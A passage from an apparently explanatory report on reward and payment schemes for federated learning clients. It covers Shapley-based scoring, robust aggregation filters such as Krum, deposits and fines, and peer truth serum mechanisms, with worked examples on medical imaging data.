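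Tastan and colleagues tested ShapFed on chest X-rays from two classes, tuberculosis and normal, using five clients with equal amounts of data. One client had only tuberculosis scans, another had only normal scans, a third had equal amounts of both, and the other two had uneven mixes. ShapFed's scores closely followed Shapley values computed from validation accuracy, while an older method that compares whole updates instead of single columns gave one of the unbalanced clients far too much credit. The two single-class clients scored lowest under both ShapFed and the Shapley values, even though each had more scans of its class than any other client. A hospital that has only scans of a rare disease would likewise score low.

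The ShapFed paper's measure of fairness has the same bias. A method is fair by this measure if clients that train good models alone also get good models back, and ShapFed beat federated averaging on it on all three datasets. In the CIFAR-10 test, the rare-class client also had its share of the other nine classes, so its own model was the best of the four. A client with only the rare class would train a model that gives every image the same label. That model would be right 10% of the time, so giving the client the worst model back would count as fair.

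Comparing a client with the combined update could also produce the wrong scores in larger federations. For a client with no rare examples, the rare label is always wrong, so its training pushes that column slightly the other way. Suppose the rare-class client pushes by +1 and each of the others by −0.1. With three others, the combined push is positive and the rare-class client scores 1. With 20 others, the combined push is negative, so the only client with examples of the class scores −1 and the other 20 score 1. Tastan and colleagues tested with four to six clients, too few to show whether this happens in practice.

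### Paying for a smaller gap between patient groups

A model can also do badly on a group of patients rather than on a class. Pandl, Leiser and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning*, simulated six hospitals, two from each of three large chest X-ray collections. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random scan with a disease above a random scan without it, and guessing scores 0.5. They computed two Shapley values for each hospital, which measured its contributions to overall performance and to the gap between groups, such as AUROC on young patients minus AUROC on old ones.

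The payment for a small gap starts from the hospital w that does most to widen it. That hospital gets nothing, and the others get more the further they are from it. If the model favours young patients, then

$$R_i = \frac{\phi_w - \phi_i}{\sum_j (\phi_w - \phi_j)}\;P\,(1-|U|)$$

where P is the money available and U is the gap. Suppose three hospitals contribute 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01 to a gap of 0.05, and the pool is 60 units. The server pays out 57 units, and the hospitals get 0, 16.3 and 40.7.

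In one experiment, three hospitals had only young patients and three had only old ones. Payment for performance gave slightly more to the hospital with young patients in two of the three pairs. Pandl and colleagues worry that such payments extend the model's bias from patients to institutions, because hospitals whose patients the model serves badly also earn less. Payment for a small gap gave much more to the hospitals with old patients, which got 9.6, 22.1 and 9.7 units, while their counterparts got 2.2, 9.2 and 4.0.

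This formula divides the money in the same proportions whether the gap is large or tiny, which is a weakness. When Pandl and colleagues separated patients by sex instead of age, the payments added up to 59.86 of the 60 units, which implies a gap of only about 0.002. Even so, the hospitals with male patients got 10.7 to 12.4 units and those with female patients got 7.7 to 9.1. A hospital can also narrow a gap by making the model worse for the group on which it performs better. Pandl and colleagues propose combining this payment with one for performance, which would discourage that if the performance payment were large enough.

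They also tested whether payment for performance rewards accurate labels. In each pair, one hospital kept its labels and the other had 2.5%, 5% or 7.5% of them flipped at random. The more labels were flipped, the further that hospital's reward fell. In one example, rewards for the three hospitals with flipped labels fell from 6.9, 5.2 and 7.0 units to 6.1, 3.0 and 5.9. Their counterparts with clean labels gained, in one case reaching 7.9 units. This makes sense because when one of two interchangeable hospitals gets worse, the other becomes harder to replace.

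Pandl and colleagues conclude that such a system gives hospitals a reason to invest in label quality. It does pay more for better labels, but the difference may be far too small. If the 60 units were worth 10,000 euros, the largest drop would cost a hospital 369 euros. Each hospital trained on 28,000 scans, so checking them all would earn about 1.3 cents per scan. The pool would have to be around 760,000 euros to pay one euro per scan. Software that flags suspicious labels would reduce the work, but probably not enough for the payment to cover it.

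The experiment also used random labelling errors and measured unweighted performance, so it didn't test what happens to a hospital that mislabels a rare disease when the score gives rare diseases more weight. Pandl and colleagues acknowledge that real labelling errors are often systematic and may be concentrated in particular patient groups.

### Early and late contributors

A class's difficulty weight falls as the model learns it. If the model has 90% accuracy on nine classes and 20% on a rare tenth, the rare class has a weight of 0.183 at a temperature of 1 and 0.992 at 0.1. Once the rare class reaches 90%, its weight is 0.1 at either temperature. At the lower temperature, a hospital that joins after that earns about a tenth as much for each point of improvement on the rare class as the first hospital did.

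Paying a lower rate as the model improves encourages hospitals to join early and directs money to where the model is weakest. But a diagnostic model that catches 20% or even 60% of cases may be useless in a clinic. The hospital that raises this from 85% to 95% gets the lowest rate, even though its contribution may be what makes the model usable.

A sole holder of a class could also gain by contributing slowly. In the two-class example, suppose the common class stays at 90% accuracy and one hospital gets all the credit for raising the rare class from 20% to 90%. FedMS sets its weights from the accuracies at the end of each round. If the hospital makes the whole improvement in one round, the classes end up equally accurate, so the rare class has a weight of 0.5 and the hospital earns 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35. If it spreads the improvement over seven rounds of ten points each, it earns 0.60 at a temperature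 of 0.1, or 0.40 at a temperature of 1. Setting the weights from the accuracies at the start of the round would remove this incentive. At a temperature of 0.1, the hospital would earn 0.70 for the single jump and 0.65 for the seven steps.

### Other reasons for low accuracy

A common class can still be hard for the model. In Pandl and colleagues' age experiment, half of the training scans came from old patients, but judging from the payments, the model still did about 0.05 worse on them. They note that some patient groups are harder to diagnose, for instance because they have several conditions at once. Under difficulty weights, every client with examples of a hard but common class would get a bonus. Because the weights add up to 1, this would leave less weight for the rare class.

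Wrong labels in the validation set can also make a class look hard. Suppose half of the validation examples labelled rare really belong to the common class, as could happen with the 1% error rate discussed earlier. A perfect model would then score 50% on the rare class and about 100% on the common one. The rare class would keep a weight of 0.62 at a temperature of 1, or 0.99 at 0.1, although there was nothing left to learn. A hospital with correct labels couldn't raise the rare-class score, but one whose labels had the same mistakes as the server's could, and it would be paid at the highest rate for doing so.

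Even with perfect labels, the server may have too few rare examples to measure anything well. With five, accuracy can only move in steps of 20 points. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80% on the rare class and 90% on the common one, which the server measures exactly:

| Rare examples right, out of 5 | Probability | Weight of rare class at T = 1 | Weight of rare class at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
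| 5 | 33% | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 2 or fewer | 6% | 0.62 or more | 0.99 or more |

At the lower temperature, two images can move the weight from 0.27 to 0.95. The same images also determine each client's score on the class, so one lucky or unlucky image can change both the weight and the score, which the server multiplies together. Averaging over many rounds helps little if the server reuses the same five images each time.

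The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $m$ examples is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/m}$. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 18 points with five examples and five points with 64. The three hospitals in the earlier example had only 50 scans of the rare disease in total, so to get the standard error down to five points, the server would need more scans for testing than the hospitals had for training. A higher temperature makes the weights less sensitive to this noise but shrinks the bonus.

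### What class scores disclose

Anyone who can see scores for each class can often work out which clients hold which classes. Tastan and colleagues show their scores in a heat map, where the client with the exclusive CIFAR-10 class stands out. They consider this insight into clients' data an advantage. Like other scores for individual clients, these rule out ordinary secure aggregation, and a server that sees individual updates can learn about clients' data from the updates alone. *FRIDA* (2024), for example, detects free riders using privacy attacks that infer details of a client's training data.

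Payment can spread this information beyond the server. At a low temperature, nearly all the money in a round goes to whoever improves the worst class, so the total paid to a client can reveal what data it holds even if the server keeps the class scores secret. On a public blockchain, anyone could look up these payments. Hospitals may not mind, since the diseases they treat are rarely secret, but the information can be more sensitive for individuals. One of Yang and colleagues' examples of a rare class is speech with a non-native accent, recorded by voice assistants at home. Others could infer something about where a device's owner comes from if the payment is unusually large.

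## Telling a rare-class client from one that harms the model

A client with a class that nobody else holds sends the server an update unlike all the others, and so does a client with wrong labels. Confusing the two is more expensive under difficulty weights, which pay most for the model's worst classes. The best-known defenses against bad updates treat any unusual update as suspect.

### Filters that discard outliers

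Plain averaging gives no protection against a client that is willing to send anything at all, which computer scientists call a Byzantine client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one such client can make a weighted average come out at any value it likes, if it knows what the others are sending. Their alternative, Krum, uses a single client's update in each round. With n clients, of which the server expects at most f to be malicious, update $V_i$ gets the score

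$$s(i)=\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i}\lVert V_i - V_j\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of the n − f − 2 updates closest to it. The update with the lowest score becomes the update for the round. MultiKrum averages several low-scoring updates instead. It usually works better in practice, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it withstands malicious clients.

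The trimmed mean works on one parameter at a time. The server drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values, perhaps a tenth at each end, and averages the rest.

Suppose eight clients return 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 for one parameter, and the 0.9 comes from the only hospital with cases of a rare disease. The plain average is 0.29. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end gives 0.22. Krum, set to tolerate one malicious client, gives the clients at 0.2 a score of 0.03 and the hospital a score of 2.19, and it returns 0.2 because that value has the lowest score. All these numbers would be the same if the 0.9 had come from a client with careless labels.

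The proofs for both filters assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Blanchard and colleagues make this assumption for Krum, and Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) make it for the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. A federation with rare-class clients violates this assumption by definition.

The filters can fail even when nobody is malicious, if clients have different mixes of classes. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit-recognising model with 20 honest clients. Each class had only a fraction as many examples as the one before it. When all clients had the same mix of classes, Krum reached 98.0% accuracy and the median of each parameter reached 97.7%. When the mixes differed, Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%, while plain averaging reached 98.75%. The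 filtered models had learned only the two or three largest classes.

A free rider can exploit this weakness just by copying. In another test where clients again had different classes, five of the 25 copied one honest client's update. Accuracy fell to 37% under Krum but only to 93% under plain averaging.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose averaging the updates in small random groups before filtering. The group averages resemble one another more than single updates do, so the filter is less likely to ignore the same client every time. However, one bad client spoils its whole group. With groups of two, a federation in which 20% of clients are malicious could have 40% bad groups. A gentler method, which limits how far any single update can pull the average, reached 98.8% accuracy in the test without attackers.

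If the main worry is wrong labels, the server may not need a filter. A client that trains honestly on wrong labels can do only limited damage, because it isn't choosing its update to hurt the model. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that when clients' data differ enough, plain averaging has a better error guarantee against such clients than the leading filters. The server still needs a way to decide which clients to pay.

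### Judging updates by whether they help

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, ask whether an update improves the model on the server's own labelled examples, instead of whether it resembles other updates. Their method, HGS-Shapley, has four steps:

1. The server compresses each update. It multiplies perhaps ten million numbers by a fixed random matrix, which leaves 1,024 numbers and roughly preserves the distances between updates.
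2. It sorts clients with similar updates into clusters. The number of clusters is about the square root of the number of clients, so 100 clients form ten clusters.
3. It estimates a Shapley value for each cluster, as if the cluster were a single client. The value function is the reduction in the model's loss on the validation set, and the server averages over 50 random joining orders.
4. It divides each cluster's value among its members.

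The last step depends on gradients, which give the direction in which a set of examples would change the model. The server computes one from its validation set, $g_{\text{val}}$, and compares it with client i's gradient, $g_i$:

$$s_i = \langle g_i,\, g_{\text{val}}\rangle$$

This alignment score is positive if the two point in broadly the same direction, and it grows with the length of the client's gradient. A client with a score of zero or less gets nothing. The others get the share

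$$w_i = \frac{\exp\left(s_i/(\tau\lVert g_{\text{val}}\rVert)\right)}{\sum_{j:\,s_j>0}\exp\left(s_j/(\tau\lVert g_{\text{val}}\rVert)\right)}$$

where τ is a temperature, set to 0.05 in the experiments. Suppose a cluster has earned 1,000 euros, its three members have alignments of 0.30, 0.05 and −0.10, and the validation gradient has length 1. The first member gets 993 euros, the second 7 and the third nothing.

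Cheng and colleagues tested this on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays, split among 100 simulated hospitals. Ten of these were the only hospitals with some rare finding, defined as one in less than 1% of scans. In a separate attack test, 30% of clients swapped labels such as "no finding" and "pneumonia". The first two columns of the table give the probability that a method ranks a random pair of clients correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives the model's AUROC under attack, compared with about 0.85 without an attack.

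| Method | Rare-class clients above other honest ones | Harmful clients below honest ones | Model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.355 | – | 0.75 |
| Fed-Influence | 0.650 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| GTG-Shapley | 0.795 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| HGS-Shapley | 0.988 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The trimmed mean did worse than guessing, ranking most rare-class hospitals below ordinary ones. Krum also did worse than guessing on handwritten characters, scoring 0.320. HGS-Shapley almost always ranked rare-class clients correctly, and the model recovered nearly all the performance it had lost to the attack.

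Fed-Influence, which estimates leave-one-out influence, was the best method not based on Shapley values. But the gap between 0.988 and 0.650 makes HGS-Shapley look like a larger advance than it is, because ordinary Shapley values estimated from 10,000 joining orders scored 0.995. The advantage of HGS-Shapley is speed. It took 14 seconds per round, while the ordinary estimate took more than five hours.

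Some of the paper's explanations are less convincing than its main results. Cheng and colleagues say that the fourth step catches harmful clients because clients with swapped labels have negative alignment and so receive no pay. But when they put all clients into one cluster, so that this step alone divided the money, detection fell from 0.99 to 0.62. They take the drop as evidence that clusters matter. Under their formula, though, a client with negative alignment is paid nothing however many clusters there are, so detection should hardly have changed.

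The fourth step also rewards exaggeration. If two clients in the same cluster have identical data and an alignment of 0.25 each, and one doubles its update before sending it, that client's alignment becomes 0.50 and it earns exp(5), or about 148, times as much as the other. The server could limit the length of updates, but Cheng and colleagues found that severe limits made the scores much less accurate, lowering their rank correlation with reference Shapley values from 0.96 to 0.68. Their proofs cover what the method does with the gradients it receives, but not whether clients would report those gradients honestly.

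### What the validation set has to contain

The zero for negative alignment is only as fair as the validation set. The validation gradient is an average over examples, so a class that makes up 1% of the set has only a small influence on it. Suppose a rare-class client's gradient has an alignment of 1 with the gradient from rare examples and −0.02 with the gradient from common ones, because learning the rare class makes the model slightly worse on the others. If rare examples make up a share p of the validation set, the client's alignment is

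$$s = p - 0.02\,(1-p)$$

which is positive only if p is above about 2%. At 5% the client gets paid. At 1% its alignment is −0.01 and it gets nothing, exactly like a saboteur.

CheXpert avoids much of this problem because one scan can show several findings, so a model can learn to recognise a rare finding without getting worse at recognising a common one. The server also held about 22,000 scans, a tenth of the data, so a finding present in 0.5% of them would appear about 110 times. The server could also train on those labelled examples itself, and would then depend much less on the hospital it was rewarding.

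Cheng and colleagues suggest generating synthetic validation data where real data are scarce, but they haven't tested how well this works. It seems unlikely to help with a disease missing from the generator's training data.

Two of the four authors work for FLock.io, which runs decentralised training networks with financial rewards, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such payments work. These networks are supposed to work without a trusted central party, but HGS-Shapley needs one because somebody has to hold the validation set and everyone else has to trust its labels.

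### Removing clients and cutting their pay

A server can also expel clients. Travadi, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness Dynamics in Federated Learning*, propose a rule for federations of a few institutions. After each round, the server compares what each client gained from the improved model with what taking part cost it. Clients that made a loss are candidates for removal, which is permanent. The server keeps the group that maximises

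$$\sum_{\text{kept}} (\text{gain} - \text{cost}) \;-\; \mu\,\frac{\text{contribution of removed clients}}{\text{contribution of kept clients}}$$

where μ sets how lenient it is towards clients that contribute a lot. In their example, two clients each lose 0.05 and a third gains 0.15. The contributions are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If μ is 0, the server removes both loss-making clients. At 0.1 it removes only the second, and at 0.5 it keeps everyone.

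Travadi and colleagues split a set of digits among five clients and corrupted 30% of one client's labels. The server removed that client very early. In another test, one client had five times as much data as the others, and its labels were fine. The server still removed it well before the rest. That client had spent more on collecting data but gained no more from the model than the others did. A hospital that pays experts to label rare scans could look much the same to the server, unless μ is high and the server recognises the hospital's contribution.

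A permanent penalty can also punish honest clients for bad luck. If an honest client has a 5% chance of a loss each round and the server shows no leniency, the client has a 54% chance of removal within 15 rounds, the longest these federations ran. Travadi and colleagues found that greater leniency increased total profit in later rounds, apparently because some losses were temporary.

*TIFF*, by Han, Khan and colleagues, keeps bad clients but pays them less. Every client pays tokens into a pool in each round. The server selects some clients to train, half for their past accuracy and half at random, and pays them by their accuracy rank. With ten clients, the top-ranked gets 10/55 of the tokens set aside for this, or 18%, and the lowest-ranked gets 1/55, or 2%. The rest of the pool goes to clients that have taken part often.

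The tests included clients that labelled their images at random. These clients received up to 18.1% fewer tokens than under random selection and equal pay, while normal clients received up to 6.9% more. The penalty was weak, since random-label clients that had paid in 1,000 tokens still got at least 750 back. In the best case, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.8%.

The accuracy figures in TIFF also come from the clients, which measure them on their own data and can make them up. Honest measurement exposes random labels, because no model can predict them, but not consistent mistakes. A client that always labels a collapsed lung as pneumonia can train a model that repeats the mistake and report excellent accuracy.

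*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* goes to the other extreme. Its scores set each client's weight in the average, though a server could base payments on them as well. In each round, the server trains a copy of the model on 500 validation images and uses the resulting update, $\Delta_{\text{val}}$, as a reference. The value of a group S is higher the closer its average update $\Delta_S$ comes to the reference:

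$$v(S) = \left(1+\frac{\lVert\Delta_S-\Delta_{\text{val}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{val}}\rVert^2}\right)^{-1}$$

The server adds up each client's Shapley values over the rounds, and a client with a negative total gets zero weight. In a test with 100 clients, 20 had systematically swapped labels, and all 20 ended with zero weight. Many of the 30 honest clients with an unusual mix of classes also ended with zero weight. With leave-one-out scores, most honest clients got a substantial weight, but the harmful clients still got a small weight.

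An honest client can get zero weight, as a simple example shows. Suppose each update is a list of ten numbers, one for each class, that add up to 1. Nine clients spread theirs evenly over the same nine classes, and the tenth client puts everything on the tenth class. The reference is 0.1 for every class. All ten clients together match it exactly, which gives a value of 1, and without the tenth client the value is 0.9. But an empty group has a value of 0.5, which drops to 0.1 if the tenth client joins first. If it joins second, the value drops from 0.9 to 0.36. Its Shapley value, the average change in value over all ten positions, is −0.09, so it gets zero weight even though the group can't match the reference without it.

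### Posing as a rare-class client

A client that labels its images at random will seem to have many rare examples if the server relies on label counts. Training on these labels also makes the model predict rare classes more often, so it correctly identifies more of the real rare cases by chance.

The careless client from the two-class example did exactly this, and still earned money under difficulty weights. Compare it with a genuine rare-class client that improves accuracy on the rare class just as much without harming the common one, on a validation set of 950 common and 50 rare examples:

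| | Rare examples found | False alarms | Share of rare labels that are right | F1 score, rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 of 50 | 95 | 9.5% | 0.13 |
| After the genuine client | 30 of 50 | 95 | 24% | 0.34 |
| After the careless client | 30 of 50 | 380 | 7% | 0.13 |

The model improves equally in both cases if the server measures only how many rare examples it finds. Once the server also counts false alarms, the careless client's contribution to the rare class disappears, and the harm to the common class remains. The alignment test in HGS-Shapley should also catch this client, since its labels would increase the model's loss on the validation set. The test works less well in the first few rounds, when the model's predictions are still close to random and random labels can't make them much worse.

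Impostors are harder to detect when they know how the scoring works. Cheng and colleagues simulated clients that used this knowledge to copy the features the scoring rewards. These clients sent large updates in the direction of the validation gradient and used the rest of each update to hide a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when an input contains a particular trigger. Detection fell from 0.99 to 0.92. The impostors still received only about a tenth as much as genuine rare-class clients, but the attackers were experts and the server had plenty of validation data.

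Without validation examples of the class, the server has to compare clients with each other or have someone check the labels. Methods based on agreement between clients are of little use when only one client holds the class. An expert could visit the hospital and relabel a few scans, which would keep the data on site. If half the rare labels are wrong, five randomly chosen scans will reveal at least one mistake 97% of the time. If only a tenth are wrong, five scans will reveal one only 41% of the time, so finding no mistakes doesn't show that the labels are good.

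### Who bears the cost of a harmful client

In the three-client example, A, B and C produced a model worth 0.933, measured by overall accuracy, and their Shapley values were 0.4448, 0.4448 and 0.0433. Suppose a fourth client, D, lowers the value of every group it joins by 0.05, and the server identifies it as harmful. D's Shapley value is −0.05 and the other scores don't change, but the model's value falls to 0.883.

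If D pays a fine equal to the damage, the others can still receive their full scores. Under limited liability, the worst the server can do is pay D nothing. The positive scores then add up to 0.933, and there is only 0.883 to distribute, so the server has to multiply each of them by

$$\frac{0.883}{0.933} = 0.946$$

and the honest clients bear a cut of 5.4%. In euros, with the undamaged model worth 10,000:

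| Client | D left out of training | D fined | D paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,768 | 4,768 | 4,512 |
| B | 4,768 | 4,768 | 4,512 |
| C | 464 | 464 | 440 |
| D | 0 | −536 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,464 | 9,464 |

Leaving D out would be best, but the server often can't tell that D is harmful until D has damaged the model. If the server has promised 10,000 euros whatever the result, the honest clients are safe and the buyer bears the loss by paying full price for a worse model.

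HGS-Shapley scales payments this way when every member of a cluster has negative alignment. Other schemes also set a minimum of zero. *SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) forecasts passenger numbers on Chinese high-speed railways, using a Shapley score that includes a bonus for rare events, and replaces negative scores with zero.

Clustering can make the outcome worse for a rare-class client. If the server puts C and D in the same cluster, the cluster's value is 0.0433 − 0.05 = −0.0067. HGS-Shapley divides this only among members with positive alignment, which here means C. So C gets a negative score, equivalent to a debt of about 70 euros, while D, which caused the damage, gets zero. This may be uncommon, since the two would need similar updates. But a client that poses as a rare-class holder is trying to send similar updates, and having only ten clusters for 100 clients makes it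 hard to separate the unusual ones.

### Deposits and fines

Each client pays a deposit before training and gets it back unless the server flags the client's work as harmful. This gets around limited liability, because the server already has the money. The deposit deters carelessness, but an honest client can lose money if the server flags its work by mistake.

Let w be a client's pay, c the cost of careful labelling and F the deposit. The server flags a careless client with probability p and a careful one with probability q, and a flagged client loses both pay and deposit. The expected profits are

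$$\text{careful: } w - c - q\,(w+F) \qquad\quad \text{careless: } w - p\,(w+F)$$

Careful labelling is the better choice if $(p-q)(w+F) \ge c$. As long as p is greater than q, a large enough deposit will achieve this. But a careful client must also expect to come out ahead, or it won't join. Both conditions can hold only if

$$w \;\ge\; c\,\frac{p}{p-q}$$

Suppose careful labelling costs a hospital 300 euros and the server catches 90% of careless clients:

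| Careful clients wrongly flagged | Lowest pay that works |
|---|---|
| 5% | 318 euros |
| 30% | 450 euros |
| 40% | 540 euros |

Client C earns 464 euros when the server scores it by overall accuracy. With a deposit of 36 euros, that is enough to keep C careful and participating if the server wrongly flags 30% of careful clients like C. If it wrongly flags 40%, no deposit works, because any deposit large enough to make care more profitable than carelessness drives C away.

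The error rate for rare-class clients matters here, not the average. A server that seized deposits based on Krum or trimmed-mean scores would take them from rare-class hospitals first. Even with a test that is equally likely to flag any honest client, many seizures can be wrongful when few clients are harmful. If 10 of 100 clients are harmful and the test flags 90% of them along with 5% of the honest ones, about a third of the seized deposits will belong to honest clients.

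The server could wait for several bad rounds before it keeps a client's deposit, which protects clients from random errors in their scores. Waiting doesn't protect a hospital whose disease is missing from the validation set, because its score will be wrong in the same way every round. An expert should check some of that hospital's labels before the server keeps its deposit.

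## Paying more for a rare label that a peer confirms

A server without true labels can't compute scores that need a validation set or determine whose deposit to keep. It can still use peer agreement payments, where it gives several clients the same unlabelled items and pays each client according to how its answers compare with the others'.

The labellers may be people, such as radiologists at different hospitals, or the clients' models. In the setting that Witt and colleagues study, each client's model labels items from a shared test set, and the client reports those labels. Paying radiologists for agreement on shared scans rewards care only on those scans, so they may still rush through their own hospital's scans. Paying for a model's labels also rewards careful labelling of the private data, because a model trained on careless labels will tend to label the shared items badly.

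### A flat bonus favours common labels

The simplest rule pays a fixed bonus whenever a labeller's answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer. For example, in the ESP game, later the Google image labeller, two players saw the same image and scored points if they typed the same label. In *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, Faltings credits the game with supplying the labels for the first practical computer vision systems.

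But players score more by typing what anyone would type. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. Few other players would recognise it, so this player does better by typing "lynx". The game's designers banned some of the most obvious words, but a server can't ban a common diagnosis that is usually right.

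The same thing happens with a rare disease. Suppose 4% of the shared scans show it. Each labeller spots it in 70% of those scans and wrongly reports it in 2.3% of the others, and their mistakes are independent. They then use the rare label for about 5% of scans. If one labeller has just seen signs of the disease, the probability that a peer reports it too is

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.7^2 + 0.96 \times 0.023^2}{0.05} \approx 0.4$$

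The labeller is probably right, since 56% of rare labels are correct at these error rates. But a peer will report "common" with probability 0.6, so a bonus of 1 for a match pays 0.4 on average for the rare label and 0.6 for the common one. Labellers would even earn slightly more by calling every scan common without looking at it. That would match an honest peer's label 95% of the time, compared with 94% for looking and reporting honestly.

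A flat bonus works when labellers believe that a peer's most likely answer is the same as their own. This belief is reasonable for easy tasks whose possible answers are about equally common.

### The peer truth serum

Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, analyse a rule that pays more for agreement on unusual answers. If R(x) is the frequency of label x among earlier reports, a labeller who reports x receives

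$$\text{pay} = \begin{cases} c/R(x) & \text{if a random peer also reports } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where c is a constant that sets the overall level of pay. With c = 1, the average payments in the example are:

| What the labeller does | Chance of a match | Flat bonus | Peer truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees signs of the disease, reports "rare" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 |
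| Sees signs of the disease, reports "common" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63 |
| Doesn't look, reports "rare" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 |
| Doesn't look, reports "common" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 |

Guessing from base rates earns 1 whatever the guess, so labellers can do better only by knowing something about the particular scan.

With perfect labels, every class adds the same amount to a labeller's expected pay, however rare it is. A share R(x) of the items belong to class x, and each of them earns c/R(x), so the class contributes

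$$R(x) \times \frac{c}{R(x)} = c$$

Under a flat bonus of 1, the rare class would contribute 0.05 and the common one 0.95. The serum therefore gives the two classes equal weight when paying for labels, as the mean of class accuracies did for client C, but it doesn't need true labels.

With imperfect labels, each class contributes c times the probability that a peer confirms it to the expected payment. In the example, this is 0.40c for the rare class and 0.97c for the common one, or 1.37c in total. Guessing earns c on average, so examining the scan earns only 0.37c more. If examining a scan costs one euro, c must be at least 2.70 euros, and at that minimum the server pays about 3.70 euros per label. The server could subtract c from every payment so that guessers earn nothing on average, but labellers without a match would then owe money, which limited liability rules out.

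### When honest reports pay best

The serum rewards honesty only if labellers hold certain beliefs. Let Pr(y | x) be the probability, in the mind of a labeller who has seen x, that a peer will report y. Honest reporting pays best if, for every other label y,

$$\frac{\Pr(x \mid x)}{R(x)} > \frac{\Pr(y \mid x)}{R(y)}$$

Faltings and colleagues guarantee this under two assumptions. The first is that labellers share a prior, meaning the same beliefs about how common each label is before they see the item, and that R is close to that prior. The second is that their beliefs are self-predicting, meaning that seeing x multiplies the probability that a peer reports x by a larger factor than it does for any other label. In the example, signs of the disease multiply the probability of a rare label by 8 and that of a common label by 0.63. With only two labels, it is enough that labellers agree more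 often than chance.

In the example, R also doesn't have to be exact. Honest reporting pays best as long as the server's published frequency for the rare label is between 3.2% and 40%. If the server published 2%, labellers would expect a higher payment for reporting "rare" even on scans that looked normal to them.

Faltings and colleagues call this kind of misreporting "helpful" because it adds reports only to labels that the server has undercounted. R then moves towards the labellers' prior until honest reports pay the most again. If the labellers' prior is closer to the true frequencies than R is, or at least lies on the same side of R as they do, R converges to the true frequencies. With three or more labels and different priors, no rule of this type can guarantee that.

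They also prove that a bounded payment rule can support helpful reporting only if the part that depends on the labeller's own report is c/R(x) for a match and zero otherwise. To see where the 1/R(x) comes from, let g(x) be the bonus for matching on x. A labeller who knows only the base rates expects R(x)g(x) from reporting x. If this were higher for one label than for another, a labeller whose beliefs had barely changed after seeing the item would report the label with the higher expected bonus, whatever the item showed. So R(x)g(x) must be the same for every label, which makes g(x) proportional to 1/R(x).

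Although this is a strong result about payments, it guarantees only that the server learns how common each label is, not that the labels are on the right scans. Helpful reporting even includes cases where everyone reports the same undercounted label without looking at the scans. Such reports may be tolerable in a customer satisfaction survey, which only needs the totals, but they are useless for training a model.

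Unsure labellers cause a further problem. The example assumes a labeller either sees a sign of disease or doesn't, but a real scan can look slightly suspicious. With R at 5%, "rare" pays better whenever the labeller thinks there is more than a 5% chance that a peer will report it. At 6%, "rare" pays 1.2 and "common" pays 0.99. A flat bonus sets the threshold at 50%, which is too high for many rare diseases, but the serum sets it so low that labellers would raise many false alarms. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study labellers who see evidence of varying strength but can give only two answers. They found that most equilibria of several well-known peer mechanisms disappear under these conditions, and designed a mechanism that gives the buyer more choice over the threshold at which labellers switch answers.

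### Counting devices in a crowd

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, tested a version of the serum on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Workers counted the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones visible in a photo of a crowd. The right answer was 34. Some workers first read that the average in earlier data was 60 devices per image, others read that it was 34, and the rest read neither figure.

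The payments were all meant to average about 5 cents:

- No bonus: 5 cents for any answer.
- Vague bonus: 1 cent, plus 4 for a "reasonable" count.
- Flat bonus: 1 cent, plus 4 if the count was within one of another worker's.
- Peer truth serum: 1 cent, plus a bonus for the same kind of match. The bonus was 1 cent if the matching count was within one of the stated average, and 6 cents otherwise.
- Bayesian truth serum: a related method in which workers also predict other people's answers.

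Each treatment ran in two batches of 50 tasks. The table gives the distance between the workers' mean answer and 34.

| Payment | No average stated | False average (60) | Correct average (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Vague bonus | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Flat bonus | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer truth serum | – | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

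When workers had read the false average, the serum reduced the error by 86% compared with no bonus, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009). Its advantage over the flat bonus was just short of significant (p = 0.06). When workers had read the correct average, the serum offered only 1 cent for matching a peer on the right answer and 6 cents for matching on a wrong one, but this didn't noticeably increase the error.

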